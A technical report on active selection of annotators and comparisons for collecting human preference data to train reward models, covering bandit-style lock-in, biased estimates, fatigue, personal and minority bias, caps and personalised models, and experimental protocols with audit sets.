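From here, the estimate of Omar's accuracy will settle near 70%. The learner returns to Nora only if that estimate falls to 57%, which has about a one in eight chance of ever happening. Otherwise the estimate of her accuracy stays at 57%, because only new answers from her could correct it. On a 50/50 comparison, an answer from Omar supplies 0.12 bits and one from Nora would have supplied 0.53, so the learner needs about four and a half times as many answers from Omar to get the same information (own arithmetic).

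Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options of unknown quality, has studied this failure in detail. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), when two options are close in quality, the guaranteed minimum chance of failure falls only with the square root of the number of initial samples, so a pilot phase four times as long may only halve the risk.

Planning a few steps ahead does not remove the risk either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of decision-makers who each control a fixed number of consecutive choices and plan them optimally, but ignore everyone who comes later. They can still give up on the better option after a few tries, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time. A learner that plans each batch of queries only for that batch's benefit faces much the same risk.

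Banihashem and colleagues cite results showing that greedy choice does nearly as well as possible in some problems where the circumstances of each decision vary enough. With annotators, this could happen if the topics varied so much that every annotator sometimes looked like the best one to ask. However, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that even in structured problems, under certain conditions, a greedy learner has a constant chance of getting stuck on an inferior "decoy" option.

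### Why underestimates last

An unlucky start distorts an estimate for longer than a lucky one. Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

This can happen even if the learner never drops an annotator. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner measures something whose true value is zero. The learner takes two measurements, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero 58.7% of the time. Low early measurements keep more weight in the final average because fewer later ones follow them.

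Denrell proves that Bayesian updating removes the bias on average across everything the learners might be learning about. With normal distributions, however, more than half of the learners still end up with an estimate below the prior mean, balanced by fewer but larger overestimates. In a pool of annotators, many would be slightly underrated and a few would be overrated.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that plain averages come out too low under several common selection rules, including greedy choice with or without some random exploration. They also give an exact formula for a case with three queries, one to each of two options and the third to whichever did better. By this formula, if Nora also gets the third query after a tie, Nora, the better annotator, looks 3.2 percentage points less accurate than she is, and Omar looks 1.1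 points less accurate than he is (own arithmetic).

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that choosing the option with the best results, or stopping when results look good, instead biases the estimate upward. A learner can therefore overrate the annotator it relies on and underrate the people it has stopped asking.

### Fatigue

Heavy use can also make a good annotator worse. In Herde and colleagues' framework, a person's answers can change during a project, for example because of tiredness, but an error model with one fixed accuracy per person cannot represent this change.

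Suppose Nora starts the day at 90% accuracy and loses one percentage point every 20 answers. After 200 answers she is down to 80%, and the learner would do better to switch to a fresh colleague who is 81% accurate. But her average so far is still 85%, so a learner that counts all her answers equally will keep asking her for almost 200 more, until her actual accuracy is close to 70% (own arithmetic). Giving recent answers more weight shortens the delay, and a daily limit on her answers avoids much of it.

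Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a recommender that ranks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Including mood and fatigue in the ranking reduced annotation errors and, to a smaller extent, improved the trained model's accuracy. The annotators were simulated, though, and the program set fatigue to lower their performance by 2% or 4%, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly real people tire of comparing chatbot responses.

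### What one person's bias costs

An annotator who is never careless can still have leanings, such as a mild liking for long responses. A simple averaging model shows what happens to them. Suppose each answer measures the reward gap directly, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a personal bias that stays the same for everything that annotator answers. The biases have variance $\tau^2$ and average zero over the population. If annotator $j$ receives a share $q_j$ of $T$ queries, the error variance of the estimated gap is about

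$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}+\tau^2\sum_j q_j^2.$$

The first term shrinks as answers arrive, while the second depends only on how the learner divides the queries between people. The second term falls as the effective number of annotators, $1/\sum_j q_j^2$, rises. This number equals the actual number of annotators when everybody answers equally often, and approaches 1 as one person's share of the queries approaches 100%. The table uses $T=1{,}000$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.09$, so a typical personal bias is 0.3 (own arithmetic).

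| Division of the queries | Effective number of annotators | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator answers everything | 1 | 0.091 |
| One answers half, ten share the rest | 3.6 | 0.026 |
| Ten answer equally often | 10 | 0.010 |
| A hundred answer equally often | 100 | 0.002 |

Asking a single annotator more questions cannot bring the variance below 0.09, and the bias outweighs the noise after about 11 answers. If one person answers half the queries, the effective number of annotators stays below four, no matter how many others share the rest.

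In practice, annotators choose between two options rather than measure the gap between them. When the gap is small, one choice under the Bradley-Terry model gives about as much information as a measurement with a noise variance of 4. The error variance then becomes 0.094 with one annotator and 0.013 with ten, so the comparison between the two cases hardly changes (own arithmetic).

In real projects, shared biases and specialisation make the problem worse than the table suggests. People from the same background, or several copies of one language model, may share a bias. With a correlation of 0.4 between personal biases, ten equal annotators give a variance of 0.042 instead of 0.010 (own arithmetic). Specialisation can hide concentration. If ten specialists each answer every comparison on a different topic, the effective number of annotators is ten for the whole dataset but one within each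 topic. A learner that estimates reliability by topic tends to produce this division, so the effective number has to be calculated separately for each topic.

### Why the error model cannot see the bias

Suppose one annotator answers every query and judges by the weights $\theta+\delta$ instead of the shared weights $\theta$. The model then fits $\theta+\delta$, and $\delta$ can't be detected from the data because all the answers are consistent with that fit. In the example with 1,000 queries, the model would give a standard error of 0.03 for the gap, while the real one is 0.30.

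The selection scores also have this blind spot. Under the shared-reward assumption, expected information gain and the D-optimal score of Liu and colleagues both treat each answer as independent evidence about $\theta$. Neither score increases merely because a query goes to a new annotator. The D-optimal score sometimes ranks less rational annotators higher because of their noise, and any spread of queries across people is incidental.

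With several annotators, differences in values show up in the data as disagreement, but a model that assumes a shared reward treats them as errors. It usually rates the minority as less reliable, as in the earlier example, where the two annotators who always agreed prevailed over the third.

Suppose four fifths of annotators prefer gentle responses and one fifth prefer blunt ones. Everybody follows their own preference 95% of the time, and the two preferences conflict in 40% of comparisons. Once the model has learned the majority's reward, a member of the minority appears to be right in

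$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.05=59\%$$

of comparisons. This person's vote then has a weight of 0.36, against 2.94 for a member of the majority. An answer to a 50/50 comparison appears to supply 0.02 bits instead of 0.71, so the learner has almost no reason to ask for one (own arithmetic). By its own measure it has found a poor annotator. In fact it has stopped collecting the answers that could have shown that a fifth of the population wants something else.

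Some work on language models builds this confusion into the definition of reliability. Huang and colleagues attribute differences in reliability to annotators' "capability, attention, and cultural background". They describe their latent true preference as a statistical summary, not a claim that only one answer is correct. But their training weights favour annotators who agree with that summary, so someone whose cultural background leads to a different answer loses influence in the same way as someone who wasn't paying attention.

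Asking the same question twice can help separate these cases. A member of the minority with a firm preference would repeat their own answer about 90% of the time, while somebody who is right 59% of the time because of random mistakes would do so only about 52% of the time (own arithmetic). *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images are, screened its annotators by comparing each person's repeated ratings. It also flagged people who gave nearly the same rating to everything, since they would pass a consistency test without looking at the images. These and other checks removed 16 of 145 annotators.

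Consistency is not a neutral standard either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict changed on many prompts. But annotators at least do not score lower on a consistency test merely because they are outnumbered.

### Who gets filtered out

The best evidence comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods for removing spammers, meaning people who answer without doing the task. It used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified spammers. In the first, 123 people judged the harmfulness of the same 350 items, and 19 were spammers. In the second, 207 crowd workers answered 16 survey questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

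The researchers ranked annotators by three reliability scores and removed the lowest-ranked. The first score was each person's average agreement with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but accounts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, fits a model in which a person either gives the true answer or follows their own spamming pattern.

On the survey data, no spam-detection score classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harm ratings, plain agreement and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best at 2% to 4%, although 15% of annotators were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%. Above 5%, every method moved the average rating away from the genuine annotators' average. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

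Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out were less random than genuine annotators, tending to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often and so gets a good agreement score, while someone with a considered but unusual view scores worse.

The evidence comes from only two datasets, both contain single ratings instead of comparisons, and the original spammer labels may contain mistakes. Still, the finding is a serious warning for annotator selection, which can exclude far more people than a spam filter does. A learner that sends nearly all its queries to the ten highest-scoring people out of 123 has in effect removed 92% of the pool.

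*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that many AI teams resist diverse annotator pools because they see subjectivity as a source of bias that makes results harder to reproduce. It also cites automated quality-control filters that disproportionately excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women. Those filters screened training data, not annotators, so they are only indirect evidence about which annotators lose work when a reliability score determines whom to ask.

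### Remedies for a dropped annotator

The simplest way to correct unlucky estimates is to assign a minimum share of queries at random. If 10% of queries go to Nora or Omar at random, Nora receives about one in twenty. She would therefore give five more answers in about 100 queries. At her usual accuracy, those answers would raise her estimate above 70%, and the learner would begin to select her over Omar. In a pool of 50 people, each person's random share is 0.2%, and the same correction takes about 2,500 queries (own arithmetic).

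*An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* compared sometimes choosing a worker at random with always asking the worker who looks best. In a simulation with 50 workers of widely varying skill, choosing at random half the time ranked the workers more accurately. On photographs of smiles labelled by 20 real crowd workers, the two methods led to similar label accuracy. Choosing workers with a probability proportional to their estimated skill gave very unstable results on those photographs.

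Random assignment asks people who have clearly failed as often as people the learner knows little about. An optimistic rule explores better by ranking annotators by the highest accuracy that is plausible for each. After the trace above, Nora's estimate of 57% has a standard deviation of 17 points. Omar's, after about 100 answers, would be 70% with a standard deviation of 5. Two standard deviations above the mean, Nora is at 92% and Omar at 79%, so the learner asks Nora. Thompson sampling instead draws one random accuracy from the belief about each person and asks whoever gets the highest draw. It would choose Nora about a quarter of the time (own arithmetic).

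*A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (2016) first chooses the item, then applies the optimistic approach to annotators whose noise is unknown. Nie and colleagues found in simulation that a rule of this type soon removed the bias in the estimate for the best option, whereas the bias remained under greedy choice. The optimistic approach sends some queries to annotators who turn out to be poor. With a large and changing crowd, it can use many queries this way, because every newcomer starts with a wide range of plausible accuracies.

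None of this does much about personal bias. If 90% of queries go to one annotator and the rest go to 50 people at random, the effective number of annotators is only 1.2 (own arithmetic). Optimistic rules also end up relying on one person, because they ask inferior annotators less often as evidence accumulates, although that person is more likely to be the best annotator.

### Remedies for personal bias

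Capping the share of queries each person answers directly limits the bias term. If nobody may answer more than a share $c$ of the queries, the effective number of annotators is at least $1/c$, so a cap of 10% guarantees at least ten.

How much information is lost by capping one annotator's share of the answers depends on how good the other annotators are. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and everybody else is right 85% of the time, a 10% cap reduces the information per answer by about 24%. If everybody else is right only 70% of the time, the loss is 70% (own arithmetic). The cap should be a share of the answers rather than a fixed number. A limit of 40 answers per person, as in the reading-difficulty data, guarantees an effective number of annotators of 318 over all 12,728 answers, but only 35 over the first 1,400.

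After collection, the learner can reweight the answers without asking more queries, by averaging each annotator's answers first and then averaging across annotators. In the example where one person answered half the queries and ten shared the rest, this reduces the error variance from 0.026 to 0.010 (own arithmetic). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to check whether prolific annotators dominate its summary figures. The figures changed by less than one point per category, which suggests that uneven workloads do not always matter. But reweighting cannot recover the views of people who answered no queries.

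If groups are likely to differ in their values, a quota can reserve a share of the queries for each group. This requires personal information about annotators, and group membership predicts an individual's values only roughly. A quota is also nearly useless if the learner still assumes that everyone shares one reward. With the vote weights from the example of gentle and blunt responses, a minority that supplies 20% of the answers has only 3% of the total weight (own calculation). For the quota to help, the learner would have to measure each person's reliability against their own group or fit a separate reward for each group.

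The most complete remedy is to put the bias into the model by giving each annotator a personal deviation $\delta_j$ from the shared weights:

$$P_j(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_j(\theta+\delta_j)^\top z\big).$$

The deviations average zero, and the learner estimates their spread. An annotator who consistently prefers blunt responses can now have both a large $\delta_j$ and a high $\beta_j$, whereas the shared-reward model allowed only a low $\beta_j$.

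This also changes which queries look valuable. In the averaging model, $k$ answers from one person have a precision (inverse variance) of $1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2/k)$. With the numbers above, 100 answers from one annotator give 10.0, and ten more from the same person add only 0.09. Ten answers from a new annotator add 5.3, almost 60 times as much (own arithmetic). A learner with this model spreads its queries across annotators without a cap on how many each one gets, and it returns to a trusted annotator when the others are noisy enough.

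A model that gives each annotator a personal deviation from a shared reward needs more data, including answers from several people to the same kind of comparison. Otherwise it cannot separate the deviations from the shared reward. Learning a full set of personal weights for every annotator is infeasible when the reward has thousands of features. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes a personalised model that reduces this problem by predicting a person's weights from information about them, using a matrix that lets tastes vary along only a few dimensions. Even then, somebody has to decide whose deviations should average to zero. If they choose the annotators who happened to sign up, the shared reward will describe those annotators and not the people who will use the system.

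### When concentration is right

If annotators differ only in independent random noise, it is best to concentrate queries on the least noisy one. *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* notes that a learner who knew every annotator's noise level should always do this. This is the case $\tau^2=0$ in the formula above, where the second term vanishes and only the quality of the answers matters.

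The case for relying on a few annotators is stronger when expertise is rare. If two legal arguments are being compared and one contains a definite error, a specialist who is right 90% of the time supplies as much information as about 73 people who are right 55% of the time (own arithmetic). Spreading such queries across many annotators would waste most of the budget. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* argues on similar grounds that when the pool of workers is very large, it isn't worth paying to rank the poor ones accurately.

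A specialist with a personal bias can still be the better choice if the bias is small. By this report's own calculation, with 1,000 queries, one specialist gives a lower error variance than ten ordinary annotators if the specialist's bias variance is below 0.009, meaning a typical bias about a third as large as an ordinary annotator's. A bias that small seems plausible when judging whether a program runs correctly, but much less so when judging whether a reply is kind. A project that covers both can concentrate the correctness queries on specialists and cap each annotator's share of the kindness queries.

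There is a good case for finding a second expert even where experts are scarce. If the two are equally good and their biases are independent, splitting the queries evenly between them halves the bias variance, and adding more experts could remove at most the remaining half.

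## Running the procedure and testing whether it helped

A single procedure has to combine the error model, the score, the tests of annotators and the cap on each person's share. Even a sound procedure may do no better than random selection, so part of the budget should go towards comparing the two. The running example is a project with 1,000 responses, 50 annotators and a budget of 5,000 answers.

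### The protocol, step by step

1. Build the pool. List the responses, the comparisons that annotators may see, and the annotators themselves, with their prices, subjects and working hours. Herde and colleagues give the example of people rating electricity grids. One may have no time, another may find a query too difficult, and the cost may be unknown in advance if it depends on how long the answer takes. The list therefore needs updating before every batch. If it includes language models, the selection rule must also decide whether a person or a model should answer, and which one, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out.
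2. Set aside an audit set. Draw 500 comparisons at random, assign each to a random annotator, and keep the answers out of every later step until the final test.
3. Run a pilot. Give every annotator eight gold comparisons, and hold back four of the eight for a later check. Then collect 100 answers to open comparisons spread over topics and annotators. For their dual method, Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring the condition number of the Fisher information matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the earlier example with entries of 100 and 4, it is 25. A very high number means that the pilot has barely measured some combination of features and should continue.
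4. Fit the reward and the reliabilities together. Use an accuracy $\eta$ for people who rush and a rationality $\beta$ for people who try hard, and give annotators separate values for each topic only if they will answer hundreds of comparisons.
5. Shortlist the pairings worth scoring in full.
6. Select a batch, with a cap on each annotator's share and a few places for tests and random assignments. The batch size depends mainly on how many people work at the same time.
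7. Collect the answers. Shuffle the positions of the two options, and record who answered, how long it took and who declined. Offer a declined comparison to somebody else.
8. Refit the model to all the answers outside the audit set and the held-back gold comparisons, then return to step 5.
9. Stop when the money runs out, or earlier if the best remaining answer is worth less than its price. Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues, in *Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation* (2012), suggest stopping once the entropy of the estimate falls to a chosen level. This relies on the model's own uncertainty, so an overconfident model will stop too early.

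The audit and the pilot use 1,000 answers, which leaves 40 batches of 100.

### Scoring 25 million pairings

A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, so 50 annotators give 24,975,000 possible combinations of annotator and comparison. There are far fewer if annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. With 250 prompts and four responses to each, there are 1,500 comparisons and 75,000 combinations (own arithmetic).

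Scoring time depends on which score the learner uses. If it tries out the possible answers to every query, at a millisecond per pairing, one round takes almost seven hours. Computing mutual information from 1,000 sampled rewards requires 25 billion probabilities, which takes about half a minute at a billion per second. The precision score requires less computation because it depends on the annotator only through $\beta$, so the learner can compute the gap and its variance once for each comparison and reuse them for all 50 annotators (own arithmetic).

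These shortcuts assume a linear reward on fixed features. For a reward model that also learns its features, Liu and colleagues propose replacing the feature difference $z$ with the gradient of the reward gap, which measures how the gap responds to each parameter. The full information matrix would then be too large for a big network, so they suggest diagonal or low-rank approximations. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good these local approximations are.

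A shortlist reduces the work further, but choosing it by entropy alone has the same weakness as sequential selection. If the learner keeps the 1,000 comparisons with the highest entropy, the legal comparison that nobody can answer well stays on the list, and the coding comparison may drop off. The learner should instead pair each comparison with its best available annotator, score the pair, and keep the top 1,000. Under the fixed-accuracy model with known accuracies and equal prices, that annotator is the most accurate one on the topic, so the learner needs only one score per comparison and cannot lose the best pairing. Under the $\beta$ model, the most informative annotator also depends on the gap, so the learner should try several values of $\beta$.

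The list of annotators can also be shortened. Mortágua notes that a sequential method may fix in advance how many top-rated annotators to consider for each query. With ten annotators for each of 1,000 comparisons, 10,000 pairings remain. A few of the ten places should go to people who have given few answers so far. Otherwise, the shortlist will exclude anyone whose score is low because of an unlucky start, before more answers can correct it.

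### Why the top of the list makes a poor batch

As with the dual method's batches, each score does not account for what the rest of the batch will add. Suppose the top comparison is at 50/50 and five annotators are each right 90% of the time. Pairing the comparison with any one of them scores 0.53 bits, so these five pairings may take the first five places, with an apparent total of 2.65 bits. But finding out which option is better provides at most 1 bit. After the first answer, a second adds 0.21 bits on average (own arithmetic).

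Comparisons can also be near duplicates even when their text differs. If the learner's estimate of how much annotators value brevity is uncertain, the top 100 comparisons may all pair a short answer with a long one while using 200 different responses.

The thorough remedy, as for the dual method, is to update the scores after choosing each pairing in the batch. With 10,000 pairings and a batch of 100, this means computing a million scores. A quicker rule allows each comparison only once per batch and limits how often any response may appear. This prevents exact repeats, but the batch could still be full of comparisons about brevity.

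### Hybrid-MST

*Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) prevents repeated pairs within a batch by making the comparisons form a tree. It treats the $n$ items as points and every possible comparison as a line between two of them. The algorithm calculates the expected information gain of each line, then chooses the $n-1$ lines that connect all the points without forming a loop and have the largest total gain. (This is a minimum spanning tree if each line's length is one divided by its gain.) Every item appears in the batch, and the connections help keep all the scores on one scale.

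In simulations, choosing the single best pair worked better at first, while trees worked better later, especially when annotators made many mistakes. The algorithm therefore switches to trees after $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons.

The main benefit is speed. With 100 items, choosing a comparison took 30 milliseconds in tree mode and about 3 seconds with Crowd-BT. Li and colleagues estimate that 99 comparisons of videos would take 18 seconds in tree mode if 99 people answered at once. Crowd-BT would take 30 minutes because it waits for each answer before choosing the next pair. If people answered the tree's comparisons one after another, they would take 25 minutes, so most of the time saved comes from people answering in parallel.

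The results for accuracy depend on the goal. In a simulation with 60 items, Li and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to match the results from 15 people who each compare every pair. The table shows the share of comparisons saved. Hodge-active is another method that selects pairs by information gain.

| Method | Saving for the same ranking accuracy | Saving for the same correlation with the true scores |
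|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MST | 77% | 75% |
| Hodge-active | 85% | 69% |
| Crowd-BT | 78% | none |

Hybrid-MST was better at recovering the distances between items, but Hodge-active ranked them better when the budget was small.

Hybrid-MST does not model annotators, so it cannot choose whom to ask or give anyone's answers less weight. Li and colleagues argue that the tree still gives some protection against careless answers. Their simulation could not show the disadvantage of ignoring differences between annotators, because every vote had the same 10% chance of reversal and Crowd-BT had no such differences to use. Hybrid-MST also beat Crowd-BT on two real datasets, with 209 and 328 annotators, which is better evidence that a simple method can compete.

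The switching rule does not suit a project of this size. With 1,000 responses, tree mode would begin after 499,500 comparisons, about 100 times the budget. Starting in tree mode would require batches of 999 comparisons, each about a fifth of the budget. A learned reward function also removes much of the need for a tree, because shared features already connect the responses.

### Checks and what failure looks like

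The learner can record the probability it assigns to each option before the annotator answers. Afterwards, the experimenter can group the answers by predicted probability and compare each group with what annotators chose. If they chose the favoured option only 75% of the time when the model predicted 90%, the model is overconfident and its information scores will be wrong. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* summarises these differences across ten groups as a single number, the expected calibration error.

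Pfeiffer and colleagues made such a comparison using 1,200 answers about which of two pictures contained more dots. The fitted curve matched the answers well, except that when the numbers of dots were almost equal, workers chose the left picture about 40% of the time instead of the predicted 50%. The error model had no term for position, but the software placed the pictures at random, so this habit did not favour any particular picture.

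Agreement between annotators is worth checking in the same way. If two people are each 80% accurate on gold comparisons and err independently, they should agree on 68% of comparisons with a fixed right answer (own arithmetic). If they agree on 90%, they probably share mistakes, in which case the model gives their combined answers too much weight.

The held-back gold comparisons test the reliability estimates. Four answers per person are far too few to judge an individual, since the standard error is 20 percentage points at 80% accuracy. But the 25 annotators with the highest estimates gave 100 answers in total, as did the 25 with the lowest, so the standard error for each half is about 4 points (own arithmetic). If both halves do equally well, the learner has been choosing between annotators based on noise. If the upper half does better but both fall well short of their estimates, the ranking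 of annotators is useful but the joint scores are not, because the scores depend on the size of each estimate.

Reward accuracy on the audit set is the most important check. The learner's selected queries cannot replace the audit set because they contain too many close comparisons and answers from favoured annotators. In a typical failure, the model's uncertainty keeps shrinking while its audit accuracy stays flat.

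Audit answers contain mistakes too, which can make the difference between two reward models look smaller than it is. If the audit annotators are right 80% of the time, a model with 85% accuracy will agree with 71% of their answers and one with 90% accuracy with 74%, so a five-point difference in accuracy is measured as three points. With 500 audit answers, the measured difference has a standard error of 1.4 points if the two models disagree on a tenth of the comparisons (own arithmetic). A project that expects small gains needs a larger audit set.

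It also helps to split the audit by how often the learner asked each annotator. Suppose the reward model agrees with 80% of the answers from people the learner asked often and 60% of those from people it stopped asking. If the second group did badly on the gold comparisons, dropping them was probably right, but if they did well, the learner may have excluded people with different preferences.

### The experiment that isolates joint selection

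A reward model can pass all these checks and still be no better than one trained on random queries. To find out what selection contributed, one has to compare several ways of spending the same budget, called arms.

| Arm | Comparison | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random | random |
| Comparison only | highest score | random |
| Annotator only | random | highest score for that comparison |
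| Sequential | highest score | then the best one for that comparison |
| Joint | highest-scoring pairing | highest-scoring pairing |
| Repeated labels | random | three at random for each comparison |

Comparing the joint arm with the comparison-only arm shows what choosing annotators adds. The sequential arm might do just as well as the joint arm, so the results support making the two choices together, by scoring every pairing, only if the joint arm also beats the sequential arm.

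Liu and colleagues ran the random, comparison-only, annotator-only and joint arms for their dual method, and the results show why all four are necessary. With batches of 100, choosing only the comparison did worse than random selection on all nine RewardBench test sets, while choosing both the comparison and the annotator did better than random on eight. If they had run only the joint and random arms, they would not have learned that choosing only the comparison made results worse.

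The repeated-labels arm represents the common practice of collecting several answers to each comparison and taking the majority. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings offer a theoretical explanation of why this uniform allocation is less accurate than policies that adapt to the answers. A stronger version of the baseline asks a third person only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same majority verdict as asking all three, but if annotators are 80% accurate, it takes 2.32 answers per comparison on average instead of 3, so 4,500 answers cover about 1,940 comparisons instead of 1,500 (own arithmetic).

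When arms are compared at equal cost, that cost must include everything that selection requires. If the joint arm uses 400 answers on gold comparisons, the random arm should get 400 more open comparisons unless it uses the gold ones too. The cost must also reflect prices, because a rule that favours specialists may cost more for the same number of answers. All arms except the repeated-labels arm should fit the reward with the same error model. Otherwise, a gain from weighting answers better could look like a gain from choosing queries better.

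Each arm also needs more than one run, because the early answers depend partly on luck and affect every later choice. Six arms with 5,000 answers each require 30,000 answers per repetition. A team that can't collect that many could drop the annotator-only arm, or collect fewer answers per arm and repeat the runs more often.

### What simulation and replay leave out

Because of this expense, most researchers use simulated annotators or replay old data. A simulation is useful for testing the software, and it provides a true reward to compare with. But if it generates answers from the same error model that the learner fits, the learner's assumptions match the simulated annotators better than they would match people. Mistakes are independent, reliability stays constant, and errors depend on the reward gap exactly as the learner assumes, so its scores are as accurate as they can ever be.

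A fairer simulation includes annotator behaviour that the learner does not model, such as random clicks, tiredness, a preference for options in one position, or personal deviations from the shared reward. It is useful for measuring how much of the method's lead remains as this behaviour becomes more common.

Replay uses real human answers, but the learner can only ask questions that have recorded answers. If the project with 1,000 responses had recorded 5,000 answers, they would cover 0.02% of the possible pairings of an annotator with a comparison (own arithmetic), so the highest-scoring pairing would almost always be missing. If each comparison has only one recorded answer, as in PRISM, replay cannot test joint selection.

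The right answers are often unknown in replayed data. For their video and image datasets, Li and colleagues treated the scores fitted to all the answers as the truth. A method can then do well by reproducing the whole crowd's mistakes. This test also becomes easier as the budget grows, because the selected answers make up a larger share of the answers used to fit those scores.

*On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) argues that experiments with live annotation are too laborious and expensive for most academic research, and that replay may be one reason why active learning sometimes fails to beat random sampling. The paper suggests that replayed results might be a lower bound on how well a method would work in practice. That seems plausible for the choice of comparisons, since a live project can offer a larger and more varied pool. It is less convincing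 for the choice of annotators, because replay leaves out how selection affects the annotators themselves, such as the fatigue of a specialist who receives one hard comparison after another.

A small grid in which every annotator answers every comparison avoids the problem of missing answers. If 50 annotators all answer the same 100 comparisons, researchers can replay any selection rule on the 5,000 answers repeatedly. The pool is small, so the test budgets must be well below 5,000 answers. Language models can fill a much larger grid cheaply, but the results would apply to model judges, not to people.

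### Tests with human answers

Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a live experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rank 12 pictures, each with 318 to 469 dots. The algorithm chose each pair by expected information gain in six trials and at random in six others. In each trial, 100 workers answered one question each.

Active selection reduced the uncertainty faster and gave more accurate estimates of the pictures' relative strengths, and both differences were statistically significant. Workers made more mistakes under active selection because the algorithm chose closer pairs. Since they earned a bonus only for right answers, the active trials cost about 10% less in bonuses. The experiment is good evidence for choosing comparisons actively when a right answer exists, but it provides no evidence about choosing annotators, because the algorithm never had the same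 worker twice.

The result was less encouraging in the crowd-label test mentioned earlier, from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, where active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five ways of representing uncertainty in a neural reward model. The paper's main experiments compared active and random selection for the same five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, and the learner could ask 60 questions after eight initial answers. The crowd-label test, in an appendix, repeated the comparison with human preferences that Yuan and colleagues had published in 2023, using five runs per task.

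This is not very surprising for the paper's own method. Even with synthetic answers and 12 runs per task, its active variant was ahead by only 0.01 on the summary measure, a statistically insignificant lead. The result for an ensemble of five networks is more worrying, because active selection improved the ensemble by 0.12 with synthetic answers, and that large, clearly significant gain disappeared with the crowd's answers.

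The paper suggests that the crowd's answers reflect several different preferences, which a model of a single annotator cannot represent. Ordinary mistakes could have had the same effect. The paper's main method assumes a fixed amount of noise, equivalent to about 7% wrong answers, and its performance was sensitive to this setting. According to the description of the main experiments, roughly 5% to 15% of the synthetic answers were wrong, but the appendix describes them as error-free. A setting that suits those answers may assume far too little noise for a crowd.

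The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because none of its methods modelled individual annotators or chose whom to ask. It shows that active comparisons can lose their advantage with a real crowd, but not whether selecting annotators would restore it. Testing that would require recording annotator identities, collecting several answers to the same comparisons, and including both a sequential and a joint arm.
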